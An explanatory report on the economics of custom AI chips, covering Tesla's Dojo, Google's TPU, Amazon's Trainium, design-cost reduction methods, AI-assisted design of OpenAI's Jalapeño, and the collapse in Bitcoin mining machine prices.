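Shortages of memory or packaging appear to affect how fast production of a successful chip can grow more than whether the chip succeeds. They were not the main cause of any failure described here, and Graphcore's chip did not use HBM.

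### Tesla's Dojo failed despite a guaranteed customer

Tesla developed Dojo, a supercomputer built around its own D1 chip, to train driving software on video from its cars. The first version combined D1 chips with Nvidia GPUs. Tesla had plenty of work for it, but Elon Musk closed the project in August 2025, weeks after saying he expected a second cluster to operate at scale in 2026.

TechSpot's *Tesla shuts down Dojo supercomputer project* reports that Musk wrote that it made no sense to divide resources between two quite different chip designs. One was Dojo's training chip, and the other was the AI5 and AI6 line for cars and robots. Tesla delivers more than 1.5 million cars a year, so it can spread the cost of a car chip over far more units than the cost of a training chip. The Decoder's *Tesla has shut down its Dojo supercomputer project* reports that Tesla planned to get most of its computing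 power from Nvidia and AMD, and had signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung to make AI6.

Volume is therefore a plausible reason for closing Dojo, but it may not have been the main one. Tesla had also lost much of the team. eWeek's *Tesla Ends Dojo Supercomputer, Focuses on Next-Gen AI Chips* reports that about 20 engineers had left to found a start-up, DensityAI, and that Dojo's leader, Peter Bannon, was leaving too. Tesla could also buy GPUs instead. In January 2024, Musk said the $500 million Tesla was spending on one Dojo site would buy a system with 10,000 H100s.

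Musk called Tesla's Dojo 2 "an evolutionary dead end", but BusinessGhana's *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo, 'an evolutionary dead end'* also quotes him as saying that Dojo 3 arguably lives on as many AI6 chips on one board. In January 2026 he announced that Tesla would restart work on Dojo 3 because the AI5 design was in good shape. If Tesla follows this plan, its training hardware will use a chip that it already makes for cars.

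*Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reports that Musk has since claimed AI5 could deliver two to three times the performance per watt of Nvidia's products in cars and robots, at about 10 percent of the cost. This is a forecast by the chip's owner, and it concerns work inside Tesla's own machines, not the training of large models in a data centre.

### How the TPU, Trainium and MTIA reached their present scale

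Google already had a large workload for its first TPU when it put the chip into service in 2015. Its engineers had designed the chip in about 15 months, and they reported that it ran Google's neural networks on average 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of the time. Google started renting out TPUs through its cloud in 2018. It now has an eighth generation, having released a new one about every year and a half. Its engineers can reuse circuit blocks and software from earlier generations, which a first-time designer can't do.

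According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, largely because of the TPU. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000. At that rate, Broadcom ships 6,900 TPUs, the number of chips from a 300-wafer run, every 19 hours. If Google spent as much as $2 billion a year on developing TPUs, that would be about $625 per chip.

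Outside customers add to this volume. Broadcom expects to deliver one gigawatt of seventh-generation TPUs to Anthropic in 2026 and five gigawatts of the eighth generation in 2027. SemiAnalysis identified Meta as another large customer. It also argues that the TPU's advantage in total cost of ownership is large enough that a company can negotiate a lower price for GPUs just by threatening to buy TPUs.

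Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015. It introduced Inferentia, a chip for inference, in 2019 and made Trainium available to cloud customers in 2022. By early 2026 it had more than $225 billion of revenue commitments tied to Trainium, according to Converge Digest's *Amazon Q1 2026* (2026), and Trainium2 was largely sold out. A $1 billion design budget would be less than half a percent of those commitments.

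Amazon later reported that its chips business, which also includes general-purpose processors, had reached annual revenue of more than $25 billion. Much of the demand comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both made multi-year commitments. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has said that such commitments make the company's capital spending predictable, citing one from OpenAI worth more than $100 billion. Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside customers in 2027.

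The number of Trainium chips is less certain than these revenue figures. Epoch AI is least confident in its Amazon estimates, which rely on indirect evidence, and most confident in its Nvidia estimates.

Meta has made slower progress despite having a huge workload of its own. It cancelled an early inference chip in 2022 after a small trial and bought Nvidia GPUs. In 2023 it introduced the first version of the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), a small chip for the models that choose which posts and advertisements users see. A faster version followed in 2024. Recommending posts is steady, daily work, so it suits a specialised chip well.

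Broadcom's shipments of Meta's newer custom chips were growing in 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. But Meta's production of custom chips is still small, and it also buys TPUs and GPUs. A company with a large workload has a reason to build its own chip and several chances to get it right, but its early designs can still fail.

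### Whether large buyers save by leaving Nvidia

Huang argued for years that most custom chips would fail. Wccftech's *NVIDIA CEO says most custom chip projects would end up getting canceled* (2025) reports that in June 2025 he asked what the point was of building a chip no better than one a company could buy. Two months later, in Nvidia's *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), he said that "very few products go into production" because the task is hard. Designers have to develop the processor, memory, networking and software together. He added that GPUs stay useful for longer because they handle every stage of AI work and run new kinds of model.

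Huang resigned in November 2026, and Nvidia's board has ruled out his return, according to Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang's return as CEO* (2026). The company has kept the product plans behind his argument.

Broadcom's Tan argues the opposite, that a chip designed around a company's own language models will outperform any GPU on that work. He says that Google's newest TPU for inference at least matches Vera Rubin, and that OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, runs leading models at half the cost of a GPU. Custom accelerators like these, which Broadcom calls XPUs, brought in about $12.2 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2026, or 73 percent of the company's $16.7 billion in AI revenue.

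Both men were describing products their companies sell, so independent measurements deserve more weight. In April 2026 Huang complained that neither the TPU nor Trainium appeared in SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. Amazon's Trainium3 has since appeared there, and its lead over the GB300 is probably the best public evidence that a custom chip can be cheaper. The result does not establish how Trainium3 compares with Vera Rubin.

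Huang also questioned how much customers save by using custom chips, putting Nvidia's gross margin at 70 percent and that of custom-chip suppliers at 65 percent. If a chip costs $6,400 to produce, as Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia's B200, a 70 percent margin gives a price of $21,300 and a 65 percent margin gives $18,300. The customer would save only 14 percent, before paying its own engineers.

But Broadcom does not supply the memory, so its margin applies to only part of the chip. Memory makes up about $2,900 of the B200's production cost. If a customer buys the memory at cost and pays a 65 percent margin on the other $3,500, the total price is $12,900, close to the roughly $12,000 that Epoch AI estimates Google pays for a TPU v7.

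| Supplier's margin | Price of a chip that costs $6,400 to make | Saving against Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on everything (Nvidia) | $21,300 | None |
| 65% on everything | $18,300 | 14% |
| 65% on everything except memory | $12,900 | 40% |
| 50% on everything except memory | $9,900 | 54% |

The calculation assumes that a custom chip costs as much to make as a B200, and Huang's figure for custom-chip margins may be too high. CRN reports that growing XPU sales have lowered Broadcom's overall margin, because its other products have higher margins. A customer with enough volume to make its design costs negligible could therefore save roughly 40 percent, even if its chip were no better than a GPU. That saving is consistent with Tan's argument and much larger than Huang implied.

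Huang's claim about who the customers are was better supported, but overstated. He called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said that it accounted for all the growth of the TPU and Trainium. However, Google was already the largest owner of AI computing power because of TPUs, and OpenAI has made large commitments to Trainium. Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* (2026) also finds that Broadcom now depends less on a single customer for TPUs, since it works with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

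Still, four is a very small number of customers. Tan says most demand for AI computing comes from a "concentrated group" of companies that develop leading models, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). About half of Nvidia's business comes from smaller cloud companies, governments, start-ups and other firms, which Huang says "don't buy custom chips". Few of them could keep a custom chip in full use or employ the programmers it needs.

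The cloud companies serve both groups. AWS plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years while it expands Trainium, because many of its customers already have software written for GPUs. Oracle has no accelerator of its own and uses chips from Nvidia and AMD in its data centres, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

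### When a company should abandon a chip

One successful custom chip does not guarantee that the next version will be worth making. TD Securities' *AI Infrastructure* (2025) argues that a company should judge each custom generation afresh against the best chip it could buy. By the time the first chips come back from the foundry, the company cannot recover the money it spent on design, so it should abandon a weak chip at that point regardless of how much it has cost.

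Suppose a company has spent $100 million designing a chip for a workload that would cost $1 billion to run on GPUs. If the new chips would cost $1.1 billion to make and run, the company should cancel them, because it would lose $200 million by going ahead and only $100 million by stopping. If they would cost $950 million, it should make them, even though the whole project will still cost $50 million more than buying GPUs from the start.

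TD Securities concludes that the market share of custom chips will swing from one generation to the next and may never settle. Suppliers bear some of this risk. Broadcom, for example, could lose billions of dollars in expected sales if a large customer cancelled a chip. A custom chip is easier to justify when its supplier has lower margins.

In May 2025 it forecast that sales of custom accelerators would reach about $50 billion a year by 2030, or 15 percent of the market, but Broadcom's XPU sales alone are already running at about $49 billion a year. Nvidia reports that its data-centre revenue rose 110 percent in a year to $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. Broadcom's AI chip revenue grew about twice as fast, by 221 percent according to Fierce Network, but from a much smaller base. Broadcom's XPUs still bring in only about a tenth of the combined revenue from XPUs and Nvidia's data-centre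 business, roughly the share that TD Securities gave custom chips in 2025. The XPUs' share of computing power is larger, because they cost less per unit of computing power.

By TD Securities' argument, a company can cancel most of its chips and still come out ahead, so the cancelled projects are weaker evidence than Huang suggested that companies should not try. If each attempt costs $100 million and a successful chip saves $500 million, the attempts pay off as long as more than one in five succeeds. If a smaller workload reduces the saving to $150 million, more than two in three have to succeed.

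## Can the one-time costs be cut enough to make short runs pay?

A company can sometimes cut the one-time costs enough to make a short run pay, mostly by choosing an older process node. In the earlier example, 300 wafers gave 6,900 finished accelerators, so a $100 million budget added $14,500 to the cost of each. Sharing masks or changing only a few of them saves less, because masks rarely make up more than a fifth of the budget. Reusing small dies across products could save a great deal, but mainly for firms that already own such dies. AI has helped engineers design a leading chip quickly, though nobody has shown how much money it saved.

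### Using an older process node

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) works out which node makes a custom data-centre chip cheapest once its one-time costs are included. It comes from the group that proposed the two-for-two rule. Its prices are out of date, but its reasoning still applies. A mask set cost $65,000 at 250 nm, $700,000 at 65 nm, $1.25 million at 40 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm. Licences also cost more at newer nodes. The licence for the circuit block that connects a chip to its memory cost $175,000 at 65 nm and $750,000 at 16 nm.

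They modelled chips for four jobs, including Bitcoin mining and running neural networks. The table uses their figures for the neural-network chip, and each total includes one-time and running costs. They ruled out nodes older than 40 nm for this job because chips made on them would have responded too slowly.

| Cost of the work on GPUs | Total at 40 nm | Total at 28 nm | Total at 16 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
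| $100 million | **$3.8 million** | $4.6 million | $8.7 million |
| $1 billion | $9.0 million | **$6.8 million** | $9.6 million |
| $10 billion | $60 million | $30 million | **$19 million** |

The 40 nm chip did 175 times as much work per dollar as the GPU, which cut the GPU bill by 99.4 percent. Moving to 16 nm could save only part of the remaining 0.6 percent and added $5.4 million in one-time costs, so it was worthwhile only for a very large workload. By the same method, 65 nm was the cheapest node for Bitcoin mining if the work would have cost between about $48 million and $300 million on GPUs.

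Older nodes are also closer to newer ones in energy efficiency than their names suggest. Down to 90 nm, each new generation ran at a clearly lower voltage, which saved a lot of energy. After that, voltage barely fell, so each generation brought a smaller efficiency gain while mask prices kept rising.

These results depend on a huge lead over the GPU used for comparison, Nvidia's Tesla K20X from 2012, which predates the tensor cores in today's GPUs. In the model, a 40 nm chip did about a sixth as much work per dollar as a 16 nm chip. A design with a lead of several hundredfold would still beat the GPU after that loss, but a design with a fourfold lead would fall behind it. Design was also much cheaper then. The whole 16 nm neural-network project cost $8.6 million, with 30 engineer-months of logic design, whereas even the lowest recent estimate for a 7 nm chip is about $35 million.

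Large language models give older nodes a different advantage, because they spend much of their time waiting for memory. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates how much faster a chip becomes when its designers move it from 12 nm to 3 nm and keep its size at about 800 square millimetres. The 3 nm chip fits 6.7 times as much arithmetic into the same area and runs it about 2.2 times as fast, for a 14.5-fold gain in computing. Its memory bandwidth stays the same, since designers can attach the same memory at either node. The overall gain is:

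speed-up = 1 ÷ (memory share + computing share ÷ 14.5 + delay share ÷ 2.6)

The shares are fractions of the running time on the older chip. The last share covers operations held up by delays inside the chip, which the article assumes speed up by a factor of 2.6, the square root of 6.7. For a language model with shares of 26, 64 and 10 percent, the result is 2.9. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm gives a gain of only 1.45 by the same method. Generating text one token at a time depends even more on memory. If memory took 90 percent of the time and computing the rest, a 3 nm chip would be only 10 percent faster than a 12 nm one.

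The article also describes a simulated 12 nm accelerator that beats Nvidia's 7 nm A100 by 2.5 times at running trained models, and the 5 nm H100 by 1.4 times. This is weaker evidence because nobody has built the chip, the H100 still did better at training the one language model in the tests, and the version that competes with the H100 has only 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. The assumption of equal bandwidth may also be wrong for the newest memory, because a small company may not find a ready-made interface for it at an old node. Khazraee and colleagues had this problem at 250 and 180 nm, where there were no interface blocks for the memory of their day.

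Even so, using an older node saves a lot in a short run. Suppose a 7 nm accelerator has one-time costs of $50 million, a 3 nm version has $300 million, and each copy of either costs $3,500 to make. In a run of 6,900, the total cost per chip is about $10,700 at 7 nm and $47,000 at 3 nm. If the 3 nm chip does 1.45 times as much work, the 7 nm chip still costs about a third as much for the same work. The 3 nm chip becomes the cheaper option only in runs of more than about 144,000.

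The 7 nm chip also has to beat the GPU. With half the memory of a B200, it would do roughly half as much memory-limited work, so it would take two, costing $21,500 in total, to replace one B200. That is well below the B200's list price of about $35,000 but slightly above its price after a 40 percent discount. The two 7 nm chips would also use more electricity. An older node can therefore make a short run pay, but only for memory-limited work and only if Nvidia doesn't offer a large discount.

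### Sharing masks, or changing only a few

In a shuttle run, also called a multi-project wafer, a foundry puts designs from several customers on one mask set and divides the cost among the customers. Foundries have offered this service for decades, and universities and start-ups use it to get their first working chips. A customer usually receives tens or hundreds of dies.

Sharing a mask set suits prototypes because every wafer carries every customer's design. A mask can print an area of at most 858 square millimetres at a time, and a wafer holds about 64 such areas. Suppose ten customers split a $20 million mask set equally, each with an 80 square millimetre die. Each pays only $2 million for masks, but a wafer holds about 64 copies of each die instead of 640. If one customer orders extra wafers that nobody else wants, it throws away nine-tenths of the silicon. At $20,000 a wafer, its wafer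 cost per die is then about $313, compared with $31 if the wafer carried only its own design.

That waste uses up the $18 million saving after 64,000 dies, which a private mask set could have produced on 100 wafers. A 300-wafer run is past that point. Sharing also requires small designs, because an AI die of 800 square millimetres fills almost the whole mask area and leaves no room for others. Its designers can still use a shuttle to test a small part of the chip, such as one processing unit and its memory, before they pay for full masks. This lowers the risk of an expensive respin but doesn't reduce the cost of the production masks.

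Structured ASICs also let customers share masks. A supplier designs the lower layers of a chip once, with a regular grid of transistors and memory, and sells that base to many customers. Each customer designs only some of the upper layers, where metal wires connect the transistors into a particular circuit, and pays only for those masks. The supplier can also make the base wafers in advance, which shortens the wait. But the resulting chip is larger, slower and less efficient than a fully custom one, because the transistors are not where the circuit needs them and many go unused. Khazraee and colleagues mention "significant penalties" of this kind. If an accelerator's selling point is efficiency, these penalties could easily cancel its lead over a GPU.

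Taalas applies the same idea to language models and avoids much of the penalty, because its base is already an AI accelerator. The lower layers contain circuits that suit many models, and the wiring in about two upper layers reportedly sets the weights of one model. If a 6 nm mask set has 70 masks and costs $10 million, two average masks would cost about $300,000. Adapting the chip to a new model would then cost far less than designing a new chip, although Taalas still has to recover the cost of the base.

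Taalas says 24 people developed its first chip, the HC1, for about $30 million. The chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, at about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. In February 2026, Taalas said this was nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative, with a twentieth of the hardware cost and a tenth of the power. It acknowledged that storing the weights at low precision made the model's answers somewhat worse. The public could try the chip, so the method works for a small model.

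One-time costs are harder to cut for larger models, which must be split across many chips with different wiring. At 8 billion weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips. At $300,000 per chip design, the masks alone would cost about $38 million for every new model. Denser circuits would lower that cost, but the hard-wired system proposed by Liu and colleagues still needs 16 different dies and $184 million.

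The chip also becomes outdated when its model does. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the HC1. If AI prices keep falling five- to tenfold a year, even a twentyfold cost advantage will last only 1.3 to 1.9 years. The two-month turnaround that Taalas promises would speed up the next chip but wouldn't update those already in use. Hard-wiring therefore suits steady jobs for which an old model remains good enough, such as sorting messages or transcribing speech, and those jobs must be big enough to use all the chips in the run.

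### Reusing small dies in several products

Designers can also build a large chip from several small dies, called chiplets, in one package. If a package contains eight copies of a die, 10,000 packages spread that die's one-time costs over 80,000 copies. Designers can also reuse the die in another product. AMD's MI300X accelerator has eight compute dies, and its MI300A combines six of the same dies with three CPU dies. AMD's commercial success with these chips shows that the engineering works, but AMD sells in high volumes, so short runs may still not pay.

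Zhang and Shen modelled short runs directly. Their software searched for the cheapest way to divide GA100, the large die in Nvidia's A100, at three production volumes. The totals below include both one-time and recurring costs.

| Design chosen for | One-time costs | Recurring cost per package | Total per package, 10,000 made | Total per package, 1 million made | Total per package, 100 million made |
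|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 packages | $51 million | $1,800 | **$6,914** | $1,851 | $1,801 |
| 1 million packages | $56 million | $1,735 | $7,380 | **$1,792** | $1,736 |
| 100 million packages | $174 million | $1,707 | $19,150 | $1,882 | **$1,709** |

The low-volume design puts the arithmetic on many small 6 nm dies and the shared cache on many cheap 28 nm dies. The high-volume design combines arithmetic and cache on one 6 nm die. It needs 12 vertical connections between dies instead of 27, so fewer packages fail during assembly and each costs about $80 less to assemble. At 100 million packages, that saving easily repays the extra $123 million in one-time costs, but at 10,000 those costs add over $12,000 to each package.

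The saving over a single large die looks even bigger. At a million packages, splitting the logic across small dies instead of keeping it all on one cuts one-time costs by $321 per package. That is $321 million in total, or about $32,000 per package in a run of 10,000. The true saving is probably smaller, because the layout cost in the model appears to be proportional to die area. GA100 repeats one processing unit 128 times, so its engineers did not have to design most of that area afresh.

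The model also leaves out software, heat and power consumption. Stacked dies are harder to cool, and a newcomer's assembly losses would probably be higher than those in the model. Even if the estimates are right, one-time costs make up about three-quarters of the $6,914 total.

*Mozart* extends sharing to a common pool of chiplets from which companies could assemble accelerators for different neural networks. Its software proposes a pool, finds the best accelerator for each network using those chiplets, and then changes the pool to see whether the results improve. With eight types of chiplet, the accelerators came within 5 percent of what an unlimited choice would achieve on energy use, and within 9 percent when the measure also included manufacturing cost. More types would have added design costs for little gain.

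Those results come from simulations of 14 nm chips, and the cost comparison assumes one to three million units and 200 different networks. The pool also helped less with generating a language model's answers, which is a large part of the work for many AI services. A small company would need a supplier to design, test and stock the eight dies, and that supplier would need enough customers to recover the cost. Standards for connecting dies from different makers already exist, but a supplier with a large range of AI chiplets would help small buyers much more, because the first company to use a new chiplet otherwise has to pay for it alone.

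### How AI helped to design Jalapeño

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a 3 nm accelerator for running language models and the clearest public example of AI-assisted design at the leading edge. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design with some help from Broadcom.

The two companies went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, compared with the 18 to 24 months that Tom's Hardware gives as usual for a chip designed from scratch. But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. The nine-month and 16-month figures are compatible if the early months went on recruiting and planning. Nine months is a fair measure of the design work, but a company starting without a team should plan on about 16.

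OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes how AI helped design the chip. OpenAI's models helped engineers explore designs, shortened each round of measurement and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report that AI shrank the matrix units by 10 percent and the units for simpler parallel operations by 8 percent. These contributions are useful but limited, and OpenAI does not claim that AI wrote most of the chip's core. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the amount of time the models saved "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits.

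AI was only one reason for the speed. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close work between its own hardware and software teams. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom reuses much of its existing logic from one chip to the next. No one has designed the same chip with and without AI, so AI's share of the saving is unknown.

Jalapeño performed well for a first chip. On three openly available models, OpenAI measured its peak throughput per kilowatt at 1.5 to 1.9 times that of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. OpenAI used each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Per chip, Jalapeño's throughput was about 11 percent higher than a GB200's on the smallest model, but 17 to 23 percent lower than a GB300's on the two larger ones. Its advantage is therefore mainly lower power use, which matters a great deal to OpenAI because electricity limits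 how many chips it can run.

Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, which makes the results more credible than a company's claim alone. They note, however, that OpenAI supplied the numbers and that the tests used single requests of a fixed length, which are easier to tune for than the long, many-step tasks of AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports that Jalapeño's peak lead over the GB300 shrinks to about 1.5 times when the GB300 predicts several tokens at once, a common way to speed up text generation.

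Nvidia's Vera Rubin is the fairer comparison, since it taped out a month before Jalapeño and uses the same generation of memory. Shan and colleagues estimate that Jalapeño produces more output per megawatt than Vera Rubin and about the same per dollar. Jalapeño may eventually produce more per dollar too, because its results, unlike Vera Rubin's, did not include speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check.

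The quick tape-out did not bring the chip into use as quickly. AI can shorten the design work, but not the time a wafer takes to get through the factory. OpenAI planned to install the first chips by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually over 2027, with most of the output late in the year. Even this fast project needed a second version, which the engineers have sent to the factory and which should deliver about 25 percent more performance per watt. By the time large-scale production begins, more than three years will have passed since the first hiring.

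### Saving time and saving money

Faster design saves money if the same number of people work for a shorter time. The 200-engineer team from the earlier example costs $120 million over two years, $80 million over 16 months and $45 million over nine months. Compared with two years, the shorter schedules would save $40 million to $75 million, or $5,800 to $10,900 per chip in a run of 6,900. This is an upper limit on what AI might have saved on such a team, because it attributes the whole gain in speed to AI and leaves out the cost of running the models. These figures do not describe OpenAI's budget, which the company has not published. Shan and colleagues say only that OpenAI "spent a bunch of money".

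The time saved may be worth more than the salaries saved. GPUs do 49 percent more work per dollar each year, so a chip that reaches the market 15 months earlier competes with GPUs that do about 39 percent less work per dollar. Both short and long runs benefit, but the gain is worth most to a company that will install many chips.

AI could cut software costs as well. OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to get three models outside its original plans running well on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double in some settings in under two weeks. If a small company could get similar help, it would need far fewer of the specialists who made Nvidia's software so hard to match. But OpenAI had its own most advanced models and many expert programmers, so its results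 may be hard to repeat elsewhere.

Anthropic plans to try the same approach. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) describes the plan as a response to a shortage of processors. *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was in early talks about manufacturing and had not committed to a design. According to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*, the company confirmed on 5 August that it was hiring engineers to design chips for its Claude models.

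Anthropic's chip team had 15 people by November and was using Claude for engineering and design work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026). Its engineers reportedly expect to need less time than Nvidia or AMD would. At $300,000 each, 15 engineers cost $4.5 million a year, compared with $60 million for a team of 200. But the team's small size is poor evidence that the chip will be cheap, because the team is still growing, it has not announced a finished design, and an outside firm may do much of the physical layout, as Broadcom does for Google.

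If AI does make design much cheaper, short runs will save more per chip than long ones. Halving a $100 million budget would cut the cost of each accelerator in the 300-wafer example from $18,000 to $10,700. Halving Nvidia's operating expenses of about $2,800 per GPU would save it only about $1,400 on each. But cheaper design would also let Nvidia and other rivals release new chips more often, which would leave a small company less time to use or sell its own.

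## How far did Bitcoin mining machines fall in price, and why?

Between May 2021 and December 2022, the resale price of the most efficient Bitcoin mining machines fell by 87 percent, and older machines lost even more. Three years later Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, was selling some new machines for about 3 percent of the 2021 peak price per unit of speed. Prices fell because mining became less profitable, not because the machines were made in low volume. The machines can only turn electricity into bitcoins, and for many owners the coins came to be worth little more than the electricity used to mine them.

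### How mining pays

Bitcoin's public record of payments is a chain of blocks, and miners compete to add the next one. A miner wins by finding an input whose SHA-256 hash, read as a number, is below a target. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so miners measure a machine's speed in guesses per second. The winner earns newly created coins, currently 3.125 per block, plus small fees from users. Most miners join pools that share the winnings in proportion to speed, which gives them a steady income.

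The Bitcoin software resets the target about every two weeks so that miners add a block roughly every ten minutes, however many machines are running. When miners add machines, the puzzle becomes more difficult and the network still pays out only about 450 new coins a day. Each machine's share shrinks. Leaving fees aside, the daily income from a unit of mining speed is:

hashprice = (coins paid out per day × coin price) ÷ total speed of the network

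Miners usually quote hashprice in dollars a day per petahash per second (PH/s), which is 1,000 TH/s.

People mined Bitcoin on ordinary CPUs in 2009. GPUs could make far more guesses for the same electricity, so miners who switched to them took a larger share of the coins. Mining difficulty rose, and CPU owners soon earned less than they paid for power. From 2013, chips that compute only SHA-256 made GPU mining unprofitable in the same way. Mining suited a specialised chip unusually well because the hash function stays the same and every Bitcoin miner needs it.

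GPUs are now far too slow to mine Bitcoin profitably. Hashprice, the daily revenue per unit of mining speed, was $19.04 on 6 December 2026 (Belov, 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*). At that rate, a fast gaming GPU making 10 billion guesses a second would earn about 0.02 cents a day. If it drew 300 watts and power cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would use 36 cents of electricity a day.

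### What a mining machine is worth

The owner of a mining machine can decide each day whether to run it. Yaish and Zohar (2023), in *Correct Cryptocurrency ASIC Pricing*, therefore treat the machine as a bundle of options, one for each period of its life. Each option lets the owner exchange electricity for coins, and when its time comes it is worth:

value = max(reward − power cost, 0)

The value can't fall below zero because the owner can switch the machine off. The machine's value is the sum of the options, with an allowance for breakdowns.

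In one example, a vendor offers the right to run a mining machine once, tomorrow. The run would produce one coin and use $250 of electricity. The coin costs $400 today and is equally likely to double or halve by tomorrow. If it rises to $800, the buyer runs the machine and makes $550. If it falls to $200, the buyer leaves the machine off and makes nothing. The expected return is $275.

The offer is nevertheless worth only $183.33, because an investor can get the same result for that price without a machine. If loans carry no interest, the investor can borrow $183.33, add $183.33 in cash and buy eleven-twelfths of a coin for $366.67. If the coin's price doubles, the holding is worth $733.33, which leaves $550 after the investor repays the loan. If the price halves, the holding is worth $183.33, exactly enough to repay the loan.

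The machine's fair value is below its expected return because the coin sells at a discount for risk. The coin costs $400 today and its expected price tomorrow is $500, a gain of 25 percent. The machine's value rises and falls by a larger percentage than the coin's, so a buyer should want a larger expected gain from it. At $183.33, the expected gain is 50 percent. Mining calculators usually just subtract the power cost from the reward at today's coin price, which gives $150. This is too low because it leaves out the owner's option to switch the machine off when the reward wouldn't cover the power cost.

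That right makes a machine more valuable when the coin's price is more volatile. If the coin could rise to $500 or fall to $320, the owner would run the machine in either case and the offer would be worth $150. If it could rise to $1,600 or fall to $100, the offer would be worth $270, because the larger rise adds to the profit and the larger fall costs the owner nothing extra. In an earlier version of their paper, Yaish and Zohar (2020) estimate that an Antminer S9, a Bitmain machine that dominated mining for years, would have been worth 16 percent more in June 2019 if Bitcoin had been as volatile as at its historical peak.

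Volatility makes a machine more valuable only if the reward can rise above the power bill while the machine still works. If the coin in the example cost $100 today, it could reach only $200 tomorrow, and the offer would be worth nothing. If the coin cost $200 and the wait were two days, it could reach $800, and Yaish and Zohar value the offer at about $61. So a machine that loses money today can still sell if a buyer thinks mining income may recover. But the machine's share of the coins shrinks as the network grows, while its power bill stays the same. If income stays below the power bill for the rest of the machine's life, every option expires worthless.

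The model probably overstates the benefit of volatility because it assumes that the network's speed grows at a steady rate. In practice, miners buy more machines and restart old ones when the coin's price jumps, so each machine gets fewer coins just when they are worth most.

Yaish and Zohar also compared their valuations with the prices Bitmain charged for the S9 on Amazon. Bitmain's prices were higher, and closer to what buyers would pay if they assumed Bitcoin's recent growth would continue. A portfolio of coins and bonds that imitated the S9 cost less and, on recent data, earned more over two years, even after trading fees. This test covers only one model, and large miners may have paid less than the Amazon price. Still, if buyers routinely assume that growth will continue, prices can fall a long way when it stops.

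### The price record

China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, so miners there had to sell their machines or move them abroad. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin ASIC Prices Hit Hard In Response to China Ban* gathered prices from hundreds of advertised sales. The table shows the average resale prices of two machines, the S9 and the much newer S19 Pro, and how much they changed from the previous month.

| Model | China | North America | Russia, Kazakhstan and neighbours |
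|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S9 | $228 (−40%) | $324 (−38%) | $408 (−18%) |
| Antminer S19 Pro | $6,052 (−44%) | $7,037 (−38%) | $9,611 (−12%) |

An S19 Pro cost 59 percent more in Russia and its neighbours than in China. Only some of the prices included shipping, but that could hardly explain a gap of $3,500. Location mattered because a machine earns nothing until its owner finds a site with power and space. Many Chinese miners sold their machines because they couldn't find such a site quickly.

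The larger fall came over the following year and a half. FXStreet reports Hashrate Index's prices for machines in three efficiency classes. Efficiency is measured in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy a machine needs to make a trillion guesses.

| Class of machine | Price per TH/s, 7 May 2021 | Price per TH/s, 25 December 2022 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient (up to 38 J/TH) | $119.25 | $15.71 | 87% |
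| Middle (38 to 68 J/TH) | $96.24 | $10.23 | 89% |
| Least efficient (over 68 J/TH) | $52.85 | $4.72 | 91% |

These figures show the worst case because they start at the peak in May 2021. The least efficient machines had last sold for about $4.72 in early November 2020, only six months earlier. Someone who bought one then and sold it at the end of 2022 lost little on the resale, while someone who bought at the peak lost almost everything.

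Used machines were also hard to sell at the quoted prices. In the autumn of 2022, most sellers asked $20 per TH/s for the S19J Pro, buyers offered $15 or less, and some deals closed at about $18, according to ForkLog's *Foundry says the ASIC-miner market is in a deflationary spiral*, which relays data from the mining company Foundry.

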